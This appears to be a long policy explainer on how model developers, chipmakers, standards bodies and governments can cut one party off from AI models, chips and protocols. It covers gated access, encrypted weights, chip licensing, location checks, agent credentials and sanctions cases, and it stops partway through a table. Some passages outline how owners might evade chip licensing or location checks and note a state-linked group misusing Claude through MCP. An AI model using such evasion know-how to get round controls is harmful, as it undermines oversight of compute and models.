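Gating has helped some defenders. Mozilla used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses by late May. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone without safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws. The advantage is temporary because other developers will eventually release models with similar skills. Its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then, and getting a flaw fixed is often harder than finding it because repairs can depend on overworked volunteers.

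One fair criticism is that the companies with the most money and staff got access first. An attacker may choose a small supplier because its defenses are weak, then use it to reach a larger company. A security vendor with access to Mythos can also sell a better product than a rival without it. This criticism was strongest in April. Since then, Anthropic has given individuals a way to get access and put $35 million in credits toward open-source security. OpenAI has also offered access to community banks, local governments and nonprofits. Small teams still have to meet security requirements and prepare evidence that a large company probably already has on file.

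Foreign defenders depend more on governments. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* cites the Financial Times in naming 14 of the countries in the June expansion, which the newspaper described as close to the United States. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the United States harms its own security if it denies allies the best defensive tools, because American banks and companies depend on foreign banks and companies. His argument applies to Indonesian or Brazilian banks as well as European ones, at least those that do business with American companies.

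The US government's role has grown since Anthropic chose its first partners. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only certain American organizations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit others. The October guide lists no nationality requirement, so a German grid operator can apply. But if the operator wants access to the Specialized tier so it can test its own power network, American officials will take part in the review.

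## What can be done when the target already holds the weights or the chips?

A provider cannot switch off a copy of the weights that the target runs on its own machines. It can take the model off download sites, which makes new copies harder to find, or revoke the license, which makes using existing copies unlawful. A developer or chipmaker can stop the target's copy only if, before the target got the weights or the chips, it designed them to need renewed permission to keep working.

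### Taking a model off a download site

In August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. This broke software for people who had never visited Runway's page, because Diffusers, a program library for running image models, relied on that page to set up other models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a post on Hugging Face, dn6, who was working on a fix, explained that the setup still worked for anyone with Runway's files saved on their computer. For everyone else it failed, even if the model they wanted to run was already on their disk, until they pointed Diffusers to a different page.

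Runway doesn't appear to have been acting against any particular user, but a removal meant to stop a criminal group would also cut off newcomers and anyone whose software downloads the files each time it starts. The group would still have the files it had already downloaded.

Nearly a year later, aki0327 (2025) reached an error page for the model, assumed the problem was an unsigned license agreement, and asked Hugging Face for access in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user replied with a link to an identical copy. By then the removal mostly inconvenienced people following old instructions.

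The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. Sometimes the copies move to another large site. Users of the model-sharing site Civitai had used models that imitate real people to make sexual images without consent. After Civitai banned these models, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

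A host can't easily predict whose software a removal will break. Hugging Face has more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that software's dependencies on models are often implicit and poorly tracked. The host can still limit the damage by removing the weights and leaving the small setup files online. Diffusers needed only those files from Runway's page, so this would probably have avoided breaking the software for most of its users. A host can also post a warning first, as Hugging Face did in an earlier dispute over rights to Runway's model. It flagged the page but left it up while it waited for a formal legal request, according to the discussion *Legal issue(s)*.

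### Revoking a license

A license sets the conditions for using the weights, and a developer can revoke one company's license without affecting anyone else's. The company will often comply, because a court could order it to stop or to pay damages, and its cloud provider may not want to host an unlicensed model. A fraud ring or a foreign military will probably ignore the revocation, so revocation works best against the parties that are easiest to deal with anyway.

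The developer may also find it hard to prove that anyone is still using the model, because it receives no records from a copy on someone else's machine. It may not even have the right to revoke permission, since some licenses don't allow this when the user has kept to the terms. However, developers are gaining more grounds for objecting to particular uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licenses with acceptable-use policies are replacing more open ones, measured by downloads on Hugging Face.

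License terms also give hosts a reason to take down copies, though hosts may apply them unevenly. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, and said that making models for "political purposes" violated the license of other software the model relied on. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of President Biden.

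A developer can always refuse to supply the next version. The target's copy then grows outdated, but this may do the target little harm if another company publishes a model that is just as good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

### Weights that need permission to run

A developer could instead publish its weights in encrypted form and control who gets the key. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, describe a file format that does this:

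1. The developer encrypts each block of weights with its own random key, then encrypts all those keys with a master key.
2. It writes rules into the file about who may load the model and on what kind of machine, and adds a digital signature that reveals any change to the rules.
3. When a user loads the model, the user's software checks some of the rules and contacts a key broker, a server that checks the others and decides whether to release the key.

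The developer can post this file publicly and still have the broker refuse one company. But Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file and has never had the key, unlike a customer the developer wants to cut off. The format relies only on software, so a customer who has decrypted the weights once could save an unencrypted copy and ignore any later refusal.

Special hardware can make that harder. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 AI chip, have an enclave, a protected area that encrypts whatever leaves it. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, the enclave can also provide attestation, a cryptographic proof that it comes from a genuine manufacturer and is running the expected software. The broker could release keys only to enclaves that provide this proof and are on machines it has approved. The customer could then use the model without seeing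 the key or the unencrypted weights.

This protection lasts only while the weights stay inside the enclave. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that a working copy can leave once a developer licenses a model for use in customers' own systems. *LoREnc* (2026), another scheme for encrypted weights, is not designed to defend against leaked keys or physical attacks on the hardware. These gaps are serious when the target owns the machine, because the target can examine the hardware for as long as it likes.

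Developers can also bind weights to a particular machine. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a fingerprint, and a device can derive a key from it instead of storing one that a thief could copy. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) explores ways to do this through software on existing devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) proposes licenses tied to a computer's secure hardware to prevent the weights from being moved to another computer. Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the design.

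A cruder lock depends on the type of hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) suggests, for example, storing weights in a number format that only two widely available platforms support, which would make the model less efficient elsewhere. Such a lock can't distinguish the target from anyone else with the same equipment. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) instead describes building the weights permanently into the chip, which would make the model very hard to copy but also very hard to take back.

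Binding stops a customer from passing the model on, but the customer can keep using it unless the permission expires. Suppose keys last 30 days and the software renews them every week. A clinic that loses its internet connection can keep using the model for another 23 to 30 days, depending on when it last renewed. A customer that the developer has decided to cut off can use it for just as long, so extending the keys to protect honest users who are offline gives the target the same extra time.

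Some keys could control a single ability. *SECNEURON* (2025) describes a phone that switches to child mode and turns off social content in its copy of a model by exchanging keys, without downloading the model again.

### How a chip license works

A government could use the chips to stop a target from running any powerful model, including open-weight models that need no key. In offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid license from a regulator. Two 2024 reports introduced the idea, one by Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that manufacturers could add through firmware, the basic software built into a chip.

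Suppose a research institute in Germany runs its chips on a network with no internet connection. Its license would go through these stages:

1. **Issue.** The institute sends the regulator the identity number of each chip, by email if necessary. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, containing the chip's number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under seven days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second.
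2. **Use.** The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is for that chip, and checks that its number is higher than that of any license already used. It records the number to prevent reuse and starts counting down.
3. **Renewal.** When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license in its memory. If the institute has loaded one, work continues.
4. **Refusal.** To cut off the institute, the regulator simply doesn't send any more licenses. It doesn't need to send a signal to the chips, which keep working until they have used the licenses they already have.
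5. **Expiry.** With no licenses left, the chip shows an error message and does no more computing until someone loads a new license.

An honest owner who is offline can keep working because someone can carry the license files to the chips. Power cuts are a bigger problem. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses the unused part of its license when it shuts down, so a site with a power cut every day could use seven licenses a week instead of one.

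Owners can keep spare licenses for emergencies, but a target that expects to be refused new ones can stockpile them too. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. This would shrink both the target's stockpile and the honest owner's emergency reserve.

A chip may also have little secure space for recording which licenses it has used. Petrie estimates that it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 and each license used one, each license would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. The regulator would then have to wait up to 18 days for a chip that had just started a new license to stop, even if its owner had no unused licenses.

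Because each license applies to one chip, licensing can target a single owner, or a single site if the regulator knows which chips are there. However, if the owner is a cloud company, all its customers lose those chips along with the target. Petrie's version also can't distinguish between types of work, so an institute that loses its license over one project can no longer run its weather forecasts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option, in which an expired license slows the chip instead of stopping it.

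Researchers proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2025 partly to make such controls more selective. A second, tamper-resistant processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules about what it may do. It might allow a hospital to run a finished model but block a very large training run. Nvidia set some precedent for chips that limit one kind of work when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021. But a rule about AI training would be much harder to write, because harmless and dangerous models use similar calculations.

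Petrie thought in 2024 that manufacturers could introduce the firmware version within a year and stronger hardware in two to four years. A determined owner might still defeat the firmware by tampering with the chip. Tampering could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, so it would probably help a small laboratory more than a large data center.

### How a failure would reach allies

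Someone who stole the regulator's private key could write licenses for any chip, including ones the regulator wants to stop. They couldn't use the key to stop a chip, because a license only adds running time. Replacing the key would affect allied owners more than the theft itself. The firmware contains the matching public key, so the manufacturer would have to update every chip, and any chip that missed the update would reject the new licenses and eventually stop. Theft of the manufacturer's own signing key would be more dangerous, because the thief could make altered firmware look genuine, including firmware that disables chips.

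A faulty update could stop every chip that installs it. Petrie suggests using several meters to detect tampering and canceling the rest of a license if their readings disagree, so a meter error would penalize owners who had not tampered with their chips. A faulty update could also let chips run without a license. The manufacturer could fix the flaw, but an owner who refused the fix could exploit it indefinitely.

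Political misuse is the easiest failure to cause because it requires no technical attack. A government that controlled the licenses could cut off an ally by not renewing them. The June 2026 order cut users off from two models, but a refusal to license chips would stop every model that ran on them. Some people want control this broad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale AI development.

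Petrie's suggestion that several regulators sign each license would offer allies some protection, depending on how many signatures a chip needs. If any two of three regulators can approve a license, no single country can forge or block one. If all three must sign, forging a license is harder, but any one regulator can stop every chip by refusing.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to detect smuggling, and by itself it doesn't stop a chip from working. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one common method, in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The round-trip time gives the maximum possible distance between the server and the chip.

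Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server over fiber within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a chip that hasn't been moved may have a congested connection.

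The check identifies a chip and its rough location, but not who is using it or for what. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device at the approved site answer in its place. The harm to honest owners depends on what happens after a failed check. An inspection would take some of their time, while a ban on further purchases could be very expensive.

| Method | One owner? | One site? | One workload? | How it could harm allied owners |
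|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with a key broker | Yes | Yes, if the broker knows the machines | One model, sometimes one task | The broker fails or refuses them |
| Weights bound to a machine | Only when the developer supplies them | Yes | One model | Replacing hardware locks them out |
| Offline chip licensing | Yes, along with its customers | Yes, if the regulator knows the chips | No | The regulator stops renewing, or an update fails |
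| Location verification | Identifies the chip, not its user | Roughly | No | A slow reply makes them look like smugglers |
| Flexible guarantees | Yes, in principle | Possibly | Yes, in principle | A badly written rule blocks legitimate work |

### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. The following month, it said that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. It distinguished these from optional software that the customer controls.

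Nvidia then developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement weakens the company's earlier distinction because those customers can no longer choose whether to use the tool. However, the tool still isn't a kill switch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for a customer that fails the check.

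The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to detect whether advanced chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include location checks by a trusted server, inspections, and written certifications by an American company that controls the chips, so the bill wouldn't necessarily require tracking technology.

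The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for decades.

Supporters say the act would make smuggling harder and could benefit allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, US officials have to choose between broad export restrictions, which push foreign customers toward Chinese chips, and looser ones that smugglers exploit. If officials could verify where chips were, they could approve more sales to friendly countries. This is plausible, but the act doesn't require anyone to approve more sales.

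It is unclear how much smuggling the act might prevent. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months, an amount that is hard to call insignificant even for a company of Nvidia's size.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia's November announcement makes it harder to argue that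 location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show how well they resist a smuggler trying to fool them.

Opponents also worry that foreign customers will avoid American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for strict controls on American satellites, after which foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts. He is warning about three bills together, including sales restrictions much heavier than a location check. Still, an allied government might reasonably fear that one kind of control will lead to another.

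Some critics think the act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out that the act's inspections need only be periodic. An owner who expects an inspection could move chips beforehand. She also objects that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

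The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its license before it connects. The objection to kill switches would apply much more strongly to that bill, because an ally's chips would stop working if Washington failed to renew their licenses. Location checks don't create this risk, since the chips keep working if Washington does nothing.

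## Can one party be excluded from an open standard or protocol?

Nobody can switch off an open standard, because software that follows the published text keeps working whatever the publisher later decides. But such software is rarely useful on its own. A website needs a name that browsers can look up and a certificate that they accept, and an AI agent needs tools that will answer its requests. One party can therefore be excluded only if the organizations that supply these things refuse or withdraw them.

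| What someone withdraws | Who can do it | Whom it reaches | What the target can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site's certificate | The authority that issued it | The site and its visitors | Get a certificate from another authority |
| Trust in a certificate authority | Makers of browsers and operating systems | Every site with that authority's certificates | Move to another authority, like everyone else |
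| A domain name or registry listing | The registry or registrar | Everyone who finds the service that way | Use another name or give out the address directly |
| Hosting | The hosting company | The target's service and its users | Move to another host or its own machines |
| Membership of a standards body | The body, or a government | The member, and others who needed its technical input | Follow the published text |
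| Maintenance rights | The project's leaders | The maintainer, and users of the code they looked after | Copy the code and change the copy |

### What happens when a certificate is revoked

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the owner of a domain name and not an impostor. It links the name to a public key, a long number that anyone may know. The owner keeps a matching private key secret. Suppose a clinic wants a certificate for clinic.example:

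1. **Issue.** The clinic applies to a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to issue certificates. The authority asks it to put a particular code on its website. If the code appears, the clinic evidently controls the domain, and the authority signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date.
2. **Connection.** When a patient opens the site, the server sends the certificate and uses its private key to sign fresh data, which an impostor couldn't do.
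3. **Check.** The browser checks the name and the date. It then follows the signatures on the certificate back to an authority on a list kept by the maker of the browser or operating system.
4. **Revocation.** The authority can cancel the certificate early by publishing its serial number on a revocation list. A browser that knows about the cancellation shows a warning instead of the page.

Revoking the clinic's certificate doesn't affect the authority's other customers, unless the certificate also covers their domain names. But it is a weak way to exclude the clinic. Browsers often rely on partial revocation lists, and some load the page if they can't check whether a certificate has been revoked. The clinic can also get a free certificate from another authority within minutes. Revocation works much better against a thief who has stolen the private key, because the thief can't get a new certificate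 without controlling the domain.

Certificate authorities will soon be able to rely more on refusing renewal. The longest permitted lifetime for a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. As with chip licenses, shorter lifetimes make a refusal take effect sooner but give honest sites less time to recover if their authority fails.

A browser maker can go further and stop trusting the certificate authority itself. Suppose an authority has certified 500,000 sites and refuses to revoke the certificates of 50 fraudulent ones. If browsers stop trusting it, visitors to all 500,000 sites will see warnings, even though 99.99% of those sites had no part in the fraud. Most sites will recover quickly by buying certificates elsewhere, but the 50 fraudulent sites can do the same.

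Browser makers reject a certificate authority only when they no longer trust its work. In 2011, intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to create false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers dropped DigiNotar, and Dutch government websites that relied on it had to replace their certificates in a hurry. When Google lost confidence in the authority Entrust in 2024, its Chrome browser rejected only certificates issued after a date in November of that year. Entrust's existing customers could keep using their certificates until they expired, which gave them months to switch.

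Exclusion can also divide a shared system, as happened with website certificates. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some foreign certificate authorities stopped serving sanctioned Russian organizations, including banks. Russia responded by creating a national certificate authority, which Russian browsers accepted and the major Western ones did not, even though the banks and browsers all still followed the same technical standard. Customers who installed the Russian authority's root certificate on their computers took a risk, because the authority could in principle issue a false certificate for any other website they visited.

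### Protocols for AI agents

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, which lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. By the end of 2025, both companies had moved their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

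Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools to an AI application. The application requests a list of the server's tools, the model picks one, and the application sends the request. If the server runs on the user's own computer, this exchange needs no certificate, registry or outside account, so nobody else can interrupt it. A fraud ring that runs an open-weight model with its own MCP servers can therefore use the protocol without relying on anyone else.

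Most control points exist when someone else owns the server. A company that offers a payment tool over the internet needs a domain, a certificate and a host, and it can require customers to sign in. MCP's optional authorization rules build on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. Under OAuth, an application receives a temporary pass called an access token. The payment company can cancel one customer's token without affecting anyone else's. This is ordinary access revocation and requires no change to the protocol.

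A registry has much less power over a server. MCP's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers but doesn't run them. Removing a listing stops some people from finding a server, but anyone who already has its address can keep using it. The same month, the security company Koi Security reported that an unofficial email tool, postmark-mcp, was secretly sending copies of users' messages to an outside address. The tool soon disappeared from its download site, but every installed copy kept working and leaking mail until its user removed it.

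A2A has a similar division. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. The publisher can sign the card so that others can detect changes. Taking down the card hides the agent from newcomers, but partners that saved the card can still contact the agent.

### Credentials that identify an agent

To refuse one agent, a service must first be able to recognize it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for agents that can do a lot of damage, such as those that can make payments.

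*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) works out how an agent could also prove whom it acts for. It extends OAuth and a related sign-in standard with three credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one recording that this user has given this agent certain permissions. The separation matters for targeting. Suppose Maria uses a travel agent and a shopping agent, and 10,000 other people use the same travel agent:

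| Credential revoked | Who or what stops |
|---|---|
| Maria's | Both of her agents |
| The travel agent's | The travel agent, for Maria and 10,000 others |
| Maria's permission to the travel agent | Only the travel agent's work for Maria |

A service should revoke Maria's credential if she is a fraudster, or the travel agent's if the agent has a dangerous fault. A service that sees only an internet address can't choose between them.

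These credentials stop an agent only at services that require them. If half the payment services don't require them, a banned agent will use those. If all of them do, the system becomes an allowlist, and the organizations that issue credentials gain the power over agents that certificate authorities have over websites. An issuer that vets its customers badly could force services to choose between admitting fraudsters and refusing thousands of honest agents. People who can't get a credential would also be shut out, as with universal identity checks.

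No single system is generally accepted. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking for comments on how organizations should identify and authorize agents.

### Shutting a company out of standards work

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that American firms generally need a license to supply. Export rules also cover technical information, even when it is shared in conversation, so an American engineer who explained a design at a standards meeting might need a license if someone from Huawei was in the room.

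The government quickly tried to exempt such meetings. A temporary license issued within a week covered work on 5G, the mobile network standard. In June 2020 a broader rule let American firms without a license share low-level technology with Huawei to develop a standard in a standards organization. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) records that most of the 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule said it had not resolved the uncertainty. The exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, but other listed companies might also attend. Standards bodies don't generally ask which company a participant works for, so an American firm often couldn't find out whether any were present.

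A rule aimed at Huawei led American companies to stop sharing information in international standards bodies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), and those bodies came to see the United States as a worse place to meet. The Chinese participants could continue without the American companies.

In September 2022 the government extended the exemption to other listed companies and to some software and encryption technology. It also based the exemption on the type of activity instead of the type of organization. American firms could share the permitted technology if they were working on a standard that the participants intended to publish. They still needed a license to share it in a private conversation about something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* argues that the publication requirement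 limits unwanted transfers of proprietary technology.

The exemption for standards work lifted only one common kind of license requirement for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the government had added more than 400 companies since June 2020 under other kinds. Gesmer Updegrove's *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) was therefore too optimistic in concluding that most standards bodies could let any listed company take part fully. One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. In response to such problems, the government took qualifying standards work outside the export rules altogether in July 2024, including work on published standards, such as testing whether products comply.

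The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk of rival standards as a main reason for the change. If American firms drop out, foreign companies can write their own standards, and American manufacturers have to follow them or lose customers. Commenters also warned that companies shut out of a standards body might not disclose security flaws they found. These predictions are plausible, but most of the evidence came from companies and standards bodies that wanted looser rules, and the government didn't name a standard that had split because of the Huawei listing.

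The exemption did little to improve Huawei's access to American products, most of which it could still get only from licensed suppliers. The government could keep that restriction and protect the shared standard because it treated buying a chip differently from discussing a published specification.

### Removing maintainers from Linux

Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, faced a similar conflict in October 2024. Maintainers review proposed changes to each part of its kernel, or core. On October 18, senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that several maintainers had been removed because of "various compliance requirements", according to The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* They could return if they provided enough documentation.

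Linux removed 11 people associated with Russia from its list of kernel maintainers, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*. Several days later, the maintainer James Bottomley explained that the restriction covered anyone whose employer was owned or controlled by a party under US sanctions. To show that it didn't apply to them, a person would need documents showing that they didn't work for such an employer. Russian media reported that most of those removed had email addresses that suggested they worked in Russia.

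An email address is weak evidence of who employs someone, and the project seems to have reversed at least one of its 11 removals. A reader's comment on LWN (2024), a Linux news site, links to a record showing that Abylay Ospan was back on the list by early November. His removal was a mistake if he never worked for a sanctioned company, but it's also possible that his circumstances had changed.

Other developers objected mainly to the process. Geert Uytterhoeven asked what the rule was, called the explanation "very vague" and feared that it would allow abuse. The Insider reports that the change skipped the usual review. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse it and blamed much of the criticism on Russian "troll factories", which did not answer Uytterhoeven's question.

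The removed maintainers could still download, run and change Linux, but they lost their formal role in deciding what entered the main version. Users of the parts they had maintained, most of whom had no connection with Russia, also lost experienced reviewers. The removals had no immediate effect on sanctioned Russian companies that ran Linux on their servers.

Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate Linux community with other countries. A separate version of Linux would take a lot of work to maintain, because its developers would have to copy each security fix from the main version or write their own. Foreign projects that wanted to support both versions would also have extra work. MCP could split in the same way if its maintainers barred Chinese companies from helping to develop it. Those companies could copy the specification, change it and persuade Chinese toolmakers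 to follow their version, and anyone selling tools worldwide would have to support two protocols.

### Asking the internet's coordinators to disconnect Russia

Ukraine asked for a much broader exclusion on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Ukrainian minister Fedorov (2022) wrote to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, to request strict sanctions on Russia. He asked it to revoke Russia's country domains, such as .ru, arrange the revocation of certificates for sites using them, and shut down the root servers in Russia, which help computers find domain names.

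ICANN refused two days later. Its chief executive, Marby (2022), replied that ICANN could not disconnect a country's domains on its own and couldn't revoke certificates, because other organizations issue them. He also warned that acting on one country's request against another would do lasting damage to trust in the system. RIPE NCC, the registry Ukraine had asked to withdraw Russian organizations' internet addresses, took the same position, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*.

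Ukraine said it was targeting Russian propaganda, but its request would have blocked about five million domains, according to Silicon UK. If 5,000 of them had carried propaganda, a generous guess, 99.9% of the blocked domains would have carried none, including those of Russian shops, hospitals and critics of the war. The request would also have missed some of its main targets, such as the state broadcaster RT, which used rt.com, an address that doesn't depend on Russia's country domain.

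Russia had already been building a national domain name system, so many Russian sites could probably have stayed available inside the country, but people outside would have been unable to reach them under their usual names. People inside and outside Russia might eventually have used separate directories in which the same name led to different places. The European Union took a narrower approach that same week, banning distribution of the state outlets RT and Sputnik. Readers could get around the ban with a VPN, but it left the shared naming system unchanged.

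### Sanctions on code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash has no operator that could refuse a user. It is a set of programs that hide who paid whom on Ethereum, a public record of transactions kept by many independent computers. A user deposits 100 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in a shared pool, receives a password, and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. If five people have each deposited 100, an observer can't easily tell whose money is leaving, so lawful users help to hide criminals just by using the pool.

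According to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, the developers could originally change the pool programs. In 2020 they gave up that control through a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty of the programs impossible for anyone to alter or remove.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash's website or 37 of its programs. To comply, the code-hosting site GitHub suspended the developers' accounts, and firms that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests to those programs.

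The permanent programs kept running, and hackers who were already breaking US law could still reach them. Law-abiding users suffered much of the harm. One of the six who sued, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. The sanctions may still have hurt the North Koreans indirectly, since they had fewer lawful deposits to hide their own among.

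On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the Tornado Cash users. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreigners, and Judge Willett held that Tornado Cash's permanent programs weren't anyone's property because nobody could own, control or change them. He accepted that the government had legitimate concerns about money laundering and suggested that Congress could update the law. On March 18, 2025, the Treasury asked a lower court to pause the case, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. Three days later it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*.

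BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the court's reasoning probably wouldn't cover many similar networks, because their operators keep some control. Nearly every MCP server that offers tools over the internet also has an operator, whom a government could order to refuse a customer.

Prosecutors can also charge the people who wrote the code. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it couldn't agree on the two more serious charges. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that his retrial on those charges will begin in April 2027, and that as of August 2026 the judge had not ruled on his request to overturn the conviction. Punishing a developer may deter others from releasing such programs, but it can't stop programs that are already running.

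### A neutral standard also serves the target

These cases suggest it is better to act on accounts, hosts and operators than to exclude people from a standard's development or its shared directories. A payment company that cancels a fraudster's token leaves MCP unchanged for everyone else, and if it cancels the wrong person's token, it can issue a new one the same day. If an exclusion splits a protocol into two versions, each with its own users and products, reuniting them could take years.

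The drawback is that the target still benefits from the standard. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, with hacking tools connected through MCP, against about thirty organizations. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group could connect the same tools to another company's model, and a common protocol makes that switch easier. Improvements to MCP that help a hospital connect its software may also help such a group.

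Excluding the group from MCP's development would not have prevented this, because the group only needed the published text. The maintainers could make misuse somewhat harder by setting stronger sign-in rules for remote servers, but the group could leave those rules out of its own software. The services it attacks could refuse agents without a trusted credential, though this would also turn away some legitimate agents. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a bank's payment system, but a public library has little reason to require credentials for its catalog.

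## How do export controls and sanctions single out one party?

An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. A sanction forbids dealings with a country, company or person. Governments use both against parties they can't reach directly, by giving orders to the companies that supply those parties. Suppliers need to be able to tell whom an order covers, so officials usually define the target by something a supplier can look up, such as nationality or parent company, even when their concern is what the target is doing.

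### Six ways to draw the line

| Basis of the order | Example | Bystanders it affects | Targets it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
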